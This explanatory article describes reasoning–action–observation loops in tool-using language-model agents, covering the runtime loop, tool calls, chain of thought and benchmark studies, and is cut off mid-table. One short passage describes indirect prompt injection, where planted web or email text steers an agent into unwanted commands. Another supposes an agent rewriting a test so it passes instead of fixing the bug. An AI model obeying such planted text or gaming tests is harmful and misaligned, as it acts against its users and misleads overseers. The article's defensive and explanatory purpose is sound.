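# Reasoning–Action–Observation Loops in Language-Model Agents That Choose Every Tool Command Themselves

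## What these agents are and how one turn works

A language-model agent is a language model that can use software tools and that an ordinary program calls repeatedly until a task ends. On each round, the model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a web search, a file read or a shell command. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next round. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, and so do agents that look up answers in Wikipedia or search for security flaws in firmware. The pattern in its present form dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between written thoughts and actions.

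These agents have very little decision-making code compared with older software. A chess program, for example, contains a search procedure that lists moves and scores them. The simplest language-model agents have no such procedure, and the model chooses every next step by writing text.

### Tokens, tools and the runtime

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software represents as integers. In OpenAI's coding agent, software converts the prompt into integers, the model produces new integers one after another, and software converts those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. This process generates everything an agent does, including its commands.

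Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read and write combined in one call. The model keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software resends all of it with each new message, and an agent "remembers" its earlier commands in the same way. The history is the part of this text that records the task and the earlier rounds, limited to what the model can still read when it chooses its next command.

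A tool is a function that a developer offers to the model, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a `get_weather` tool whose input is a location. The software tells the model about its tools by inserting these descriptions into the prompt, where they take up room in the context window. The prompt does not include the code that runs the tool.

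The runtime is the program that calls the model, executes its commands and returns the results, called observations. Many authors call the runtime the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), for example, defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

A turn is one cycle of reasoning text, tool command and observation. A run is all the turns from the start of a task to its end, and a trace is the saved record of a run. Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, to mean everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

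### Who decides what

*Implicit Patterns in LLM-Based Binary Analysis* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied agents that look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs from device firmware. It covered only agents in which the model is the "sole decision-maker", meaning that "no external search algorithm or program orchestrates exploration". No search algorithm generated possible courses of action, scored them and selected one, and no orchestrator gave the model its steps or subtasks. The model received a fixed set of disassembly tools and an opening instruction, then wrote every command itself, such as listing the program's functions, disassembling the entry function, listing the text strings, or finding each place that calls a function for running system commands. Each command exposed one fragment of the program, and the model had to pick the next command without ever seeing the whole program.

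In these agents, the model chooses which tool to use, what arguments to give it and when to stop. The runtime does the rest. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*; it emits a request, and either the developer's program or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation. The runtime, or the tool it calls, also shortens long output. For example, the search tool in ReAct returned only the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page.

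Developers set the agent's limits and permissions. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a toolkit built on Claude Code, lists caps on the number of turns and on spending, both off by default. Developers can also approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for anything else.

These powers mostly don't make the runtime a second decision-maker. When the runtime blocks a call, the model still chooses what to do next. Claude, for example, receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed. A turn cap ends the run without determining which actions the model takes before then.

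Some settings do take part of the choice away from the model, though. OpenAI's interface lets a developer force a call to one particular function, so the model only fills in the arguments. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can attach a hook, a piece of code that runs before a tool does. A hook can rewrite the command, so that the environment receives one the model didn't choose. A developer who used such features on every turn would have built an orchestrator.

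### The loop, and ReAct's notation for it

Stripped of error handling for networks and the like, the runtime of a sole decision-maker fits in a dozen lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
turns = 0

while turns < max_turns:
    output = model(history)        # reasoning text, perhaps a command
    append output to history

    if output has no command:
        return output              # the model has stopped

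    if command is malformed:       observation = error message
    else if command is forbidden:  observation = refusal message
    else:                          observation = shorten(execute(command))

    append observation to history
    turns = turns + 1

return "turn limit reached"
```

In Anthropic's documentation, the same structure is a while loop that continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool request. The important line is the call to the model. The rest of the program contains nothing specific to the task, so it would be the same for booking a flight as for repairing a spreadsheet.

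The run ends when the model produces output without a command, and no step checks whether the task is done. Bolin notes that the last message may just as well be a question for the user. In ReAct, the model ended the run with an explicit command, `finish[answer]`, but the runtime didn't check whether the task was done either.

Yao and colleagues described their version in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting for reward. At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. It chooses according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is everything so far:

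cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

So far this is the standard picture. ReAct's change was to enlarge the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, that is, any text at all. An element of A is something like a search or a click. An element of L is a thought. The two have different effects on what comes next:

- After an action from A, the environment responds, and the context grows by the action and the new observation: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).
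- After a thought âₜ from L, the environment stays as it was and returns nothing, and the context grows by the thought alone: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

A thought can therefore reveal nothing new about the environment. It can still matter, because the policy takes the context as its input, and the context has changed. A thought such as "the paragraph doesn't give the date, so I should search for the founder" makes a search for the founder more probable on the next step, or at least that is the hope. (Whether written thoughts really have this effect is a separate and harder question.)

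Enlarging the action set this way makes learning harder. L is unlimited, so an agent that started from nothing could never learn which sentences are useful to write. Yao and colleagues got around this by starting from PaLM-540B, a Google language model that already wrote sensible English. They left its weights unchanged and put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each a human-written record of thoughts, actions and observations. In the question-answering examples, a thought came before every action. For text games and web shopping, where a task can take many actions, the model chose when to write a thought. It used thoughts to break questions into parts, pull facts out of observations, track progress and reword failed searches.

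Later authors divide the turn a little differently. *Middleware for LLMs* (Gu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) treats a thought and the command after it as one output, âₜ = rₜ ⊕ aₜ, where ⊕ joins the two in order as one text. Li and colleagues record each step of a trace as a triple of command, tool output and reasoning. Both descriptions fit the definition of a turn given above.

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces ReAct's forerunners. WebGPT browsed the web to gather evidence for long answers. MRKL used a language model to route subproblems to specialised modules, and SayCan used one to guide a robot's choice of physical actions. According to Yao and colleagues, earlier work of this sort mostly used the model to propose actions or plans, left a controller to choose or execute them, and did not have the model reason in words about its goals along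 the way. Hu and colleagues call ReAct's loop canonical for tool use by prompting. The main change since then is that developers train models to use tools, first on recorded tool use and then with reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole runs, so a current model needs no worked examples in its prompt to follow the loop.

### How text becomes a command

In 2022, a command was a labeled line of text. The model wrote something like `search[Colorado orogeny]` after the word "Act", and a small program matched the line against three patterns: `search`, `lookup` and `finish`. The program also had to stop the model at the end of the line, because a language model given examples that include observations will otherwise invent the next observation.

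Current models produce structured tool calls. The developer declares each tool with a schema, a formal description of the inputs and their types, and the model emits the name of a tool with arguments in that format. A request to run a test might look like this, somewhat simplified:

```
{ "name": "shell",
  "arguments": { "command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py" },
  "call_id": "call_01" }
```

The model still generates the content of a tool call token by token, but developers have trained it on the format, and the interface returns the call in a separate field, so programmers don't have to extract it from prose. Anthropic advises programmers who are writing a pattern-matcher to extract a decision from a model's prose to make that decision a tool call instead. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls reliably fit the schema, but a call that fits the schema can still be wrong, for example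 by naming a file that doesn't exist.

When a command fails, the runtime usually returns the error message as the observation and lets the model try again. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model searching a large database of facts for a website with a certain web interface asked for the neighbours of one item along a relation that belonged to a different item. The runtime returned a message that `api.site` "is not a relation from #0", with a request to retry. On the next turn, the model used the right item and got its result. This approach depends on the model's ability to correct itself, and Gu and colleagues warn that a weak model may repeat the mistake. In their alternative, the model writes its thought and then chooses a command from a short list already filtered by fixed rules. This prevents many invalid commands, but it also means that the rules, not the model, make a small part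 of the decision.

A worse failure occurs when the runtime doesn't recognise a command. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its models' reasoning feature, warns that Claude Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as plain text when a developer has switched reasoning off. A runtime that follows the loop above would find no command in that output, treat it as a final message and end the run without executing the command.

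After each turn, the runtime appends what happened to the prompt. In Codex, Bolin reports, it adds separate items for the reasoning, the function call and the call's output, with a shared identifier linking the call to its output. The old prompt remains an exact prefix of the new one. To preserve that prefix when the user changes permissions partway through, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier message in place. The main reason is cost, since servers can reuse computation for an unchanged prefix. However, this also keeps mistakes, dead ends and outdated instructions in the prompt.

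### A failing test in four turns

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small Python program that reads dates. The agent has a shell and separate tools for reading and editing files.

| Turn | Reasoning text | Tool command | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I should see how the test fails before changing anything. | Run `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 1 failed. `dates.py`, line 12: time data '25/12/2026' does not match format '%m/%d/%Y' |
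| 2 | The error comes from line 12 of `dates.py`. I need to see that function. | Read `dates.py` | The file's text. A comment above line 12: "Input is day/month/year." |
| 3 | The comment puts the day first, but the format string puts the month first. The parser is wrong and the test is right. | In `dates.py`, replace `%m/%d/%Y` with `%d/%m/%Y` | 1 replacement made |
| 4 | I should check that the change fixes the test. | Run `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 1 passed |

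The runtime then calls the model once more. The model writes a sentence for the user, to the effect that the parser now reads the day before the month, and attaches no command. The run is over. (Anthropic's documentation, which works through a similar repair, counts the closing message as a turn of its own, though its turn cap ignores it.)

The command in turn 2 depends on the observation from turn 1. The user's request didn't mention `dates.py`, so the model could only have guessed the name before the error message added it to the history. Turn 3 is the only turn in which the model tries to change the program; the others gather information. A cap of two turns would have ended the run with the bug visible but unfixed.

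In turn 3, the model also chooses whether to change the parser or the test. The first error message could result from a fault in either, but the comment in the file suggests that the parser is wrong. If the model had instead rewritten the test to expect the month first, the runtime would have executed that edit too, and turn 4 would have reported a pass. Only a permission rule protecting the test file would have stopped it. Because the model is the sole decision-maker, no other part of the system distinguishes the good repair from the bad one.

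### Reasoning between commands in 2026

The table shows a thought before every command, as in ReAct. Current models follow this pattern more loosely. Claude models that support what Anthropic calls interleaved thinking can reason after each tool result before acting again, and OpenAI describes the same ability in its reasoning models. Developers can't switch reasoning off entirely on the strongest current models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject such a request, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra does too. But Claude may skip reasoning when a request is simple, so a turn can consist of only a command and an observation.

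Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the difference with a question about revenue. The model has to multiply 150 units by $50 and compare the result with a monthly average from a database. Without interleaving, it reasons once at the start, calls the calculator, and then queries the database without reasoning again. With interleaving, it writes a short thought after each tool's result. The tools and the final answer are the same both times. This is an example from a manual, not an experiment, but it shows that the loop can run without reasoning text between commands.

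Outsiders mostly can't read this reasoning any more. In 2022 it was ordinary text. Anthropic now returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its recent models return an empty field by default. OpenAI's interface doesn't return the raw reasoning either. The reasoning is still sent back and forth in encrypted form because the model needs it. A developer who returns a tool result to Claude has to send the earlier reasoning back unaltered with it. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier user requests by default, while the GPT-5.6 family keeps whatever reasoning is available.

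The history the model reads can therefore contain text that is missing from the developer's trace. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between commands for the person watching. A neat sentence before an edit in a trace may be one of these updates, while the actual reasoning is hidden.

Agents also no longer always alternate between one command and one observation. A model can request several tools in one turn, and Anthropic's toolkit runs read-only tools, such as file searches, at the same time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes an option that lets the model keep reasoning or call other tools while a slow one is still running, and get the result later under the original identifier. Users can also send corrections while the agent is working. The model still picks the commands, but the latest observation may not belong to the latest command.

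### In what sense this is a control loop

In a control loop, a controller acts on something, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat is the standard example. The agent's loop has the same form, with the observation as the feedback. A system without feedback is called open-loop. Gu and colleagues mention one such system, Chameleon, in which the language model writes out a whole sequence of tool uses before any of them has run. An open-loop agent given the date parser would have had to name the file and the repair before seeing the error.

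The controller in the agent's loop is the model's next-token distribution, the table of probabilities that it produces for each position in the text. Write h for the history, r for the reasoning text and a for a command made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. The probability of that command, once the reasoning is on the page, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | h, r) = P(x₁ | h, r) × P(x₂ | h, r, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | h, r, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

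The policy, which maps a history to a next command, averages this over all the reasoning the model might have written:

π(a | h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) · P(a | h, r)

This sum covers far too many texts to compute. The runtime instead samples one piece of reasoning and then one command. Two runs from the same history can therefore differ on the next turn, and the history records the alternatives the model passed over only if the model wrote them down. Li and colleagues make the same point about their agents, which have no data structure for open paths or rejected candidates. For the model to return to an abandoned lead, something in the history has to make that return probable.

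Unlike a thermostat, which calculates the gap between a target temperature and a measured one, an agent has its target only as words in the task description, and any comparison happens inside the model. A test result of "1 failed" comes close to a measured error, which is one reason software repair suits these agents so well. Many tasks provide no such signal. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines agents as systems that use feedback to adapt their policy, but within a run the model's weights usually stay fixed, so the rule that turns histories into commands does too. The agent behaves differently in turn 4 than in turn 1 because the model receives a longer history.

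### When the runtime rewrites the history

If only the history changes from turn to turn, then editing the history influences the agent's decisions. Long runs make such editing necessary because the history grows with every observation and the context window has a fixed size. The runtime eventually has to replace the older part of the history with something shorter, which is commonly called compaction. Anthropic's toolkit automatically summarises older messages as the window fills up and keeps the most recent exchanges, though Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. Codex at first had the model write the summary, but now calls a dedicated service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted.

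Li and colleagues' runs typically took 130 to 300 steps, more than one context window could hold, so the traces contain resets at which a new instance of the model started from a compressed summary of the analysis so far. They still count the model as the sole decision-maker, which fits their definition because no other component selected a command. But the case is borderline, because a summary that leaves out a half-explored function makes the model much less likely to return to it. How much this matters depends on who writes the summary and what instructions they have. The omission is at least the model's own if the model writes the summary, but if a separate service writes it, that service shapes every later choice even though the trace still shows one model issuing all the commands.

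## How the loop differs from chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write intermediate reasoning before its answer, often by showing it worked examples. It became popular in 2022, some months before ReAct, and ReAct's written thoughts build on it. A model reasoning about which file contains a bug may write much the same sentences whether or not it can open the file, but in a ReAct loop the text also includes output from the tools the model calls, such as the file's contents.

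### Two probability distributions

Write q for the prompt and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the reasoning and the answer after it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the probability of the whole text is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor comes from the model. Once the prompt ends, nothing else contributes a token.

In the loop, text from the model alternates with text from the environment. Let s be the state of the environment when the run starts, such as the contents of every file on a disk, most of which the model can't see. For turn t, write hₜ for the history, rₜ for the reasoning, aₜ for the command and oₜ for the observation. The probability of a run is then a product over its turns:

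P(run | q, s) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ, aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | s, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ)

P is still the model. E is the environment's rule for producing observations. It depends on the hidden state and on the commands so far, since earlier commands may have changed the environment. The hidden state doesn't appear in the model's factor because the model reads only the history.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop similarly for models that can run Python code. It treats text-only reasoning as the special case in which the model is not allowed to issue commands, so the E factors disappear and the first formula remains.

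### What an observation can add

Suppose the model needs to find out something about s. In chain-of-thought prompting, it computes its reasoning r from the prompt, its weights θ and some random draws. Once the prompt and the weights are fixed, nothing in that computation depends on s, so P(r | q, θ, s) = P(r | q, θ) for every possible s. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

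P(s | q, θ, r) = P(s | q, θ) × P(r | q, θ, s) / P(r | q, θ) = P(s | q, θ)

Someone who knew the prompt and the weights, and could work out everything that follows from them, would therefore learn nothing about s from reading the reasoning. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the reasoning and the hidden state s is zero given the prompt and the weights, however long or clever the reasoning is.

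An observation can change the belief:

P(s | h, a, o) ∝ P(s | h) × E(o | s, h, a)

States that made the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it. (If the tool would have returned the same text in every state, the belief stays where it was.)

The condition "given the prompt and the weights" matters because a model's weights contain a lot of information about the world, and writing out reasoning can help the model retrieve it. It can also help the model work out what known facts imply. Chain-of-thought prompting helps with sums, for example, which have no hidden state because the question already determines the answer. But the prompting can only help a model use information it already has. Yao and colleagues describe such reasoning less formally as "not grounded in the external world".

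### A setting in one of eight files

Suppose a setting is in exactly one of eight files, and nothing in the prompt or the model's weights makes any file more likely than another. A model without tools has a 1/8 chance of naming the right file, no matter how long it reasons about naming conventions. Sampling many chains of thought and taking the majority answer doesn't improve those odds.

Now give the model a tool that takes a list of files and returns only "yes" or "no", according to whether the setting is in any of them. If the setting is in file 6, a run might go like this:

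| Files in the query | Observation | Files still possible | Chance that a guess is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (before any query) | | 1 to 8 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1/4 |
| 5, 6 | yes | 5, 6 | 1/2 |
| 5 | no | 6 | 1 |

Each answer halves the possibilities, so it provides one bit of information. Finding one file among eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so three queries always suffice. An ordinary text search would be faster because it returns the name of the matching file, which provides all three bits at once.

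The model in this example could choose all three questions in advance. If they covered files 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7, the answers together would identify the file. The gain comes from the observations, and an open-loop agent could get it too. Feedback matters in cases like the date parser, where the name of the file to open came from an error message.

Real files are rarely equally likely. A model that has read a lot of code might give `settings.py` a probability of one half, and its unaided guess would be right half the time. It still couldn't tell from reasoning alone whether `settings.py` was the right file in this project.

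### Commands have consequences

A bad chain of thought wastes only tokens if nobody acts on it, so a developer can discard it and sample another. Some methods depend on this, such as self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for each question and takes the most common answer. Yao and colleagues tested it with 21 samples per question. If an agent that emails customers were sampled the same way, each of the 21 runs could send an email.

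Commands that only read, such as a file search, are mostly harmless to repeat. Others change the environment, and some changes can't be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the sampled calls. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated. The sample also predates much of the growth in agents during 2026.

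How an agent should use its reasoning depends on whether it can undo a mistake. It loses little by guessing at a file search and looking at the result, but it needs to make the right decision before deleting a database, because an observation may reveal the mistake too late to fix it.

### Outside text in the same stream

In chain-of-thought prompting, only the model adds text after the prompt, whereas in the loop, web pages and emails can enter the same context as the user's instructions and contain instructions of their own. An attacker who plants such text may get the agent to issue a command the user never wanted, which is called indirect prompt injection. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating all untrusted content as hostile once it enters the model's context. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues,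 2026) reports on a public competition in which people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model proved vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single exchange, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

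### The model's own commands aren't evidence

Only the observations in the history provide new information about the environment, but a model trained to predict text may also treat its own past commands as evidence. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the resulting error self-delusion.

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices and rewards, but the records don't include what the expert knew. When the model has to choose a box itself, it doesn't know which is right, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2.

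What should it now believe about the prize? In the training records, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1. If the model treats its own choice as one more record, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model is now certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. The mistake is that the expert's choice depended on the location of the prize, while the model's own choice didn't. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which Ortega and colleagues write with the do-operator from the theory of causality:

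P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

An agent can find out what is in a box by looking inside. It can learn from the effects of that action, but not from the fact that it chose to take it.

This error can compound over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines in which the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that treats its own choice as the expert's will multiply the odds that the machine it just tried is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, but the imitator ends up doubling them. In one of three 20-round runs, this imitator played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. In another, it also settled mostly on a wrong machine. In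 all three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine. Six short runs only illustrate the pattern, but the odds calculation explains why it occurs.

The same could happen with the eight files. Suppose a model has learned from records of engineers who already knew where to look, so those who opened file 5 usually found the setting there. If an agent opens file 5 as a guess, its history looks like that of an engineer who knew. The observation should correct the error if the tool returns the whole file and the setting isn't in it, but if the tool cuts the output short, the agent may carry on as though file 5 were the right place.

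Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. They also describe a training remedy in which developers let the model act, ask an expert what they would have done at that point, and train the model towards the expert's choice. This needs an expert on hand, because old records don't include what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning should also help, since an agent that mistakes its guesses for evidence will tend to earn less reward. Developers now train agents with reinforcement learning, so current models may suffer less from self-delusion than models that only imitate text. This is an inference from the theory, as Ortega and colleagues ran no experiments on large language models.

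### ReAct's tests on PaLM-540B

ReAct's experiments compared chain-of-thought prompting with the loop on the same model, PaLM-540B. They are now mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date and the tools were crude. Two of the four tests involved factual questions or claims. HotpotQA has questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. The other two used simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebShop is a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products.

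| Test | Chain of thought | Acting without thoughts | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, exact matches | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER, accuracy | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld, success with the best of six prompts | not tested | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop, success | not tested | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The ReAct loop scored higher than chain of thought on FEVER and slightly lower on HotpotQA. To find out why it did worse on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 runs by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs that got stuck repeating themselves, and 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

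By a rough estimate from these shares and the overall scores, chain of thought got about 40% of all questions wrong through invention and 11% through bad reasoning, while ReAct got none wrong through invention and about 34% through bad reasoning. Access to Wikipedia stopped the invention, but having to work in small steps around search results seems to have made the reasoning worse. Combining the methods worked best. On HotpotQA, falling back on self-consistency whenever ReAct failed to answer within seven steps raised the score to 35.1%.

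ALFWorld and WebShop have no chain-of-thought scores because a model can't complete their tasks, such as putting a clean plate on a table, without acting. Both methods tested used the loop, but only ReAct wrote thoughts. The gap between 45% and 71% is therefore evidence about the value of thoughts within the loop, not about the loop itself. The gap also depends on the prompt. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, with a low of 48%.

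### Did the examples do the work?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct's gains in ALFWorld had little to do with thoughts. Yao and colleagues had always given the model two worked examples of the same type as its task, so a model that had to heat an egg saw two heating tasks. Verma and colleagues suspected that the model was mostly copying these examples. To test this, they altered the examples and ran four newer models. Some prompts moved all the thoughts to the beginning, some replaced each thought with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath, and some used examples of a different type of task.

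| Model | ReAct prompt | Thoughts moved to the start | Stock phrase as thought | One example of another type | Both examples of another type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 6.6% |

The results support the part of the criticism about thoughts fairly well. Three of the four models did better with the thoughts moved to the start, and the same three did about as well or better with an empty phrase in place of real thoughts. Claude was the exception, and its score fell from 56.6% to 30%. GPT-4 and Claude ran on only 60 tasks each, so their scores could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, but chance doesn't easily explain a fall as large as Claude's.

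The journal version of *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added runs with no thoughts at all. One version of GPT-4 scored 70% without thoughts and 26.7% with the ReAct prompt. Claude did better with the ReAct prompt, scoring 56.6%, compared with 43.3% without thoughts. The paper also tested models on WebShop, where none scored above 8% with any prompt, which is too low to show much about the differences between prompts.

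The claim that similarity drives performance is harder to judge, because the prompt didn't list the game's commands and the model could learn them only from the examples. In the runs with two examples of another type, a heating task came with two examples of putting an object somewhere, which never show the command for heating. A model might fail that test because it can't generalise or because it never saw the command. The results with one matching example also support this doubt. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did as well with one as with two, though GPT-3.5-Instruct did much worse.

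To test synonyms, Verma and colleagues replaced words such as "cabinet" with "cupboard" in the examples, but their software also replaced letters inside other words. In the prompt they printed, the command `open` had become `oballpointpen`. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell to 1.6% on this test, but we can learn little from that about the effect of synonyms.

One experiment avoids both faults and supports the criticism. Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two objects there. The examples contained every command the model needed, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Much of this model's performance therefore depended on how similar the examples were to the task, even when they included the right commands. It is unclear how much similarity contributed to the original gain on PaLM-540B, because Yao and colleagues gave both of their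 methods the same examples, with thoughts for one and without them for the other.

None of this weakens the argument about observations, because every variant kept the loop. Even with the prompt that Verma and colleagues call chain of thought, the model acted and read results after its opening thought. The dependence on a few matching examples is mostly a problem of 2022-style prompting, which current agents no longer need.

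### Good reasoners don't automatically use tools

Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will call tools to get observations. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B that developers had trained to write long reasoning before answering. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition maths problems, it scored 66.0% without tools. When they offered it a Python tool, it made essentially no calls, and its score fell to 58.0%. Since it didn't use the tool, the drop must have come from the changed prompt or from chance. A smaller model in the same family also lost four points while hardly ever calling the tool.

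When the model did call Python, it sometimes did so too late to help. On one counting problem, it worked through the whole derivation in text and got 75.625, which can't be a count. It then wrote a program that repeated its wrong assumptions instead of testing them. The program ran correctly and rounded the result down to 75, but the right answer was 88.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the model, first on another model's tool-using runs and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its score with Python rose to 82.5%, compared with 71.0% without Python. It used code more to try small cases and search through possibilities than to do exact arithmetic.

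This gain came from Python, which gave the model reliable computation that it couldn't do well in text. No information was hidden in the strict sense, because a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it and a program's output follows from its code. Observations can therefore help either by revealing facts about the environment or by supplying results that the model would get wrong. The eight-file argument covers only the first case.

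### Tool calls in the middle of reasoning

In 2022, chain of thought and ReAct had visibly different formats. With interleaved thinking, a model's text can look like one long chain of thought with search results in it. If the provider runs the tool on its own servers, the user may see only a pause and an answer.

The two distributions still differ, because the search results come from E and the rest comes from P. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that their agents' traces "differ fundamentally from chain-of-thought reasoning" because they rest on real tool calls and observable program states. The difference also causes problems in training. Cheng and colleagues saw reinforcement learning runs become unstable and collapse, which they attribute partly to tool outputs in the model's history that the model didn't generate.

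In another experiment, they trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on runs with tools, then tested it without any. The model still wrote programs, but with no environment to run them, it made up their outputs and reasoned from those. Its text-only score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and it hit the length limit on 44% of its attempts. Adding text-only examples to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

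Those texts had reasoning, commands and what looked like observations in the right order, but the model had written all of it, so every token came from P. If the model had been looking for the setting in one of eight files, it could have written out searches of all eight and still named the right file only one time in eight.

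## Whether the written reasoning decides the next command

Reasoning text can't reveal anything new about the environment, but the model reads it when it writes the command that follows. In the date-parser run, the model wrote that the parser was wrong and the test was right, and then edited the parser. That sentence could have played several roles:

- It could have been computation for the present command. Without it, the model might have edited the test instead.
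- It could have been a note for later turns. It made no difference to the edit, but it stayed in the history for the model to use.
- It could have been only a description. The model would have issued the same commands without it, then and later.

A trace looks the same whether or not the written reasoning decides the next command. The history h influences both the reasoning r and the command a, so the two tend to agree even if r has no effect on a. A model that decided to edit the parser as soon as it read the comment in the file would probably still write reasoning in favour of that edit.

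To find out, a researcher has to change the reasoning and keep the history fixed. This is fairly easy with an open model, because the researcher can delete the reasoning or put other text in its place and let the model continue. In the do-notation from the two-box example, the comparison is between

P(a | h, do(r)) and P(a | h, do(r′))

If the probabilities of the possible next commands stay the same whatever text replaces the reasoning r, then r had no effect on the command. Deleting older reasoning from the history tests whether the model was using it as notes.

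### The file-lock task

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran these interventions on agents in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for at most eight turns.

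The first observation shows whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches a random file between locked and unlocked. The job's output names the file but does not include its new state. The agent can use a turn to check one file, or it can work out the state from the history. If `beta.log` started locked and the job has switched it once, it is now unlocked, and a second switch locks it again. All observations and commands stay in the prompt in every condition, so the agent always has the evidence it needs to work out the state.

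Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models whose reasoning a researcher can switch off without changing the weights. They counted every command to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder, and called it a violation if the file was locked. The violation rate V is the fraction of these commands that were violations.

One study compared an agent that wrote only commands with three agents that reasoned on every turn. One of the three kept only its earlier commands in the prompt, another also kept its short visible replies, and the third kept all its earlier output, including the reasoning.

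| Condition | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3-8B: tasks completed | Qwen3.5-9B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: tasks completed |
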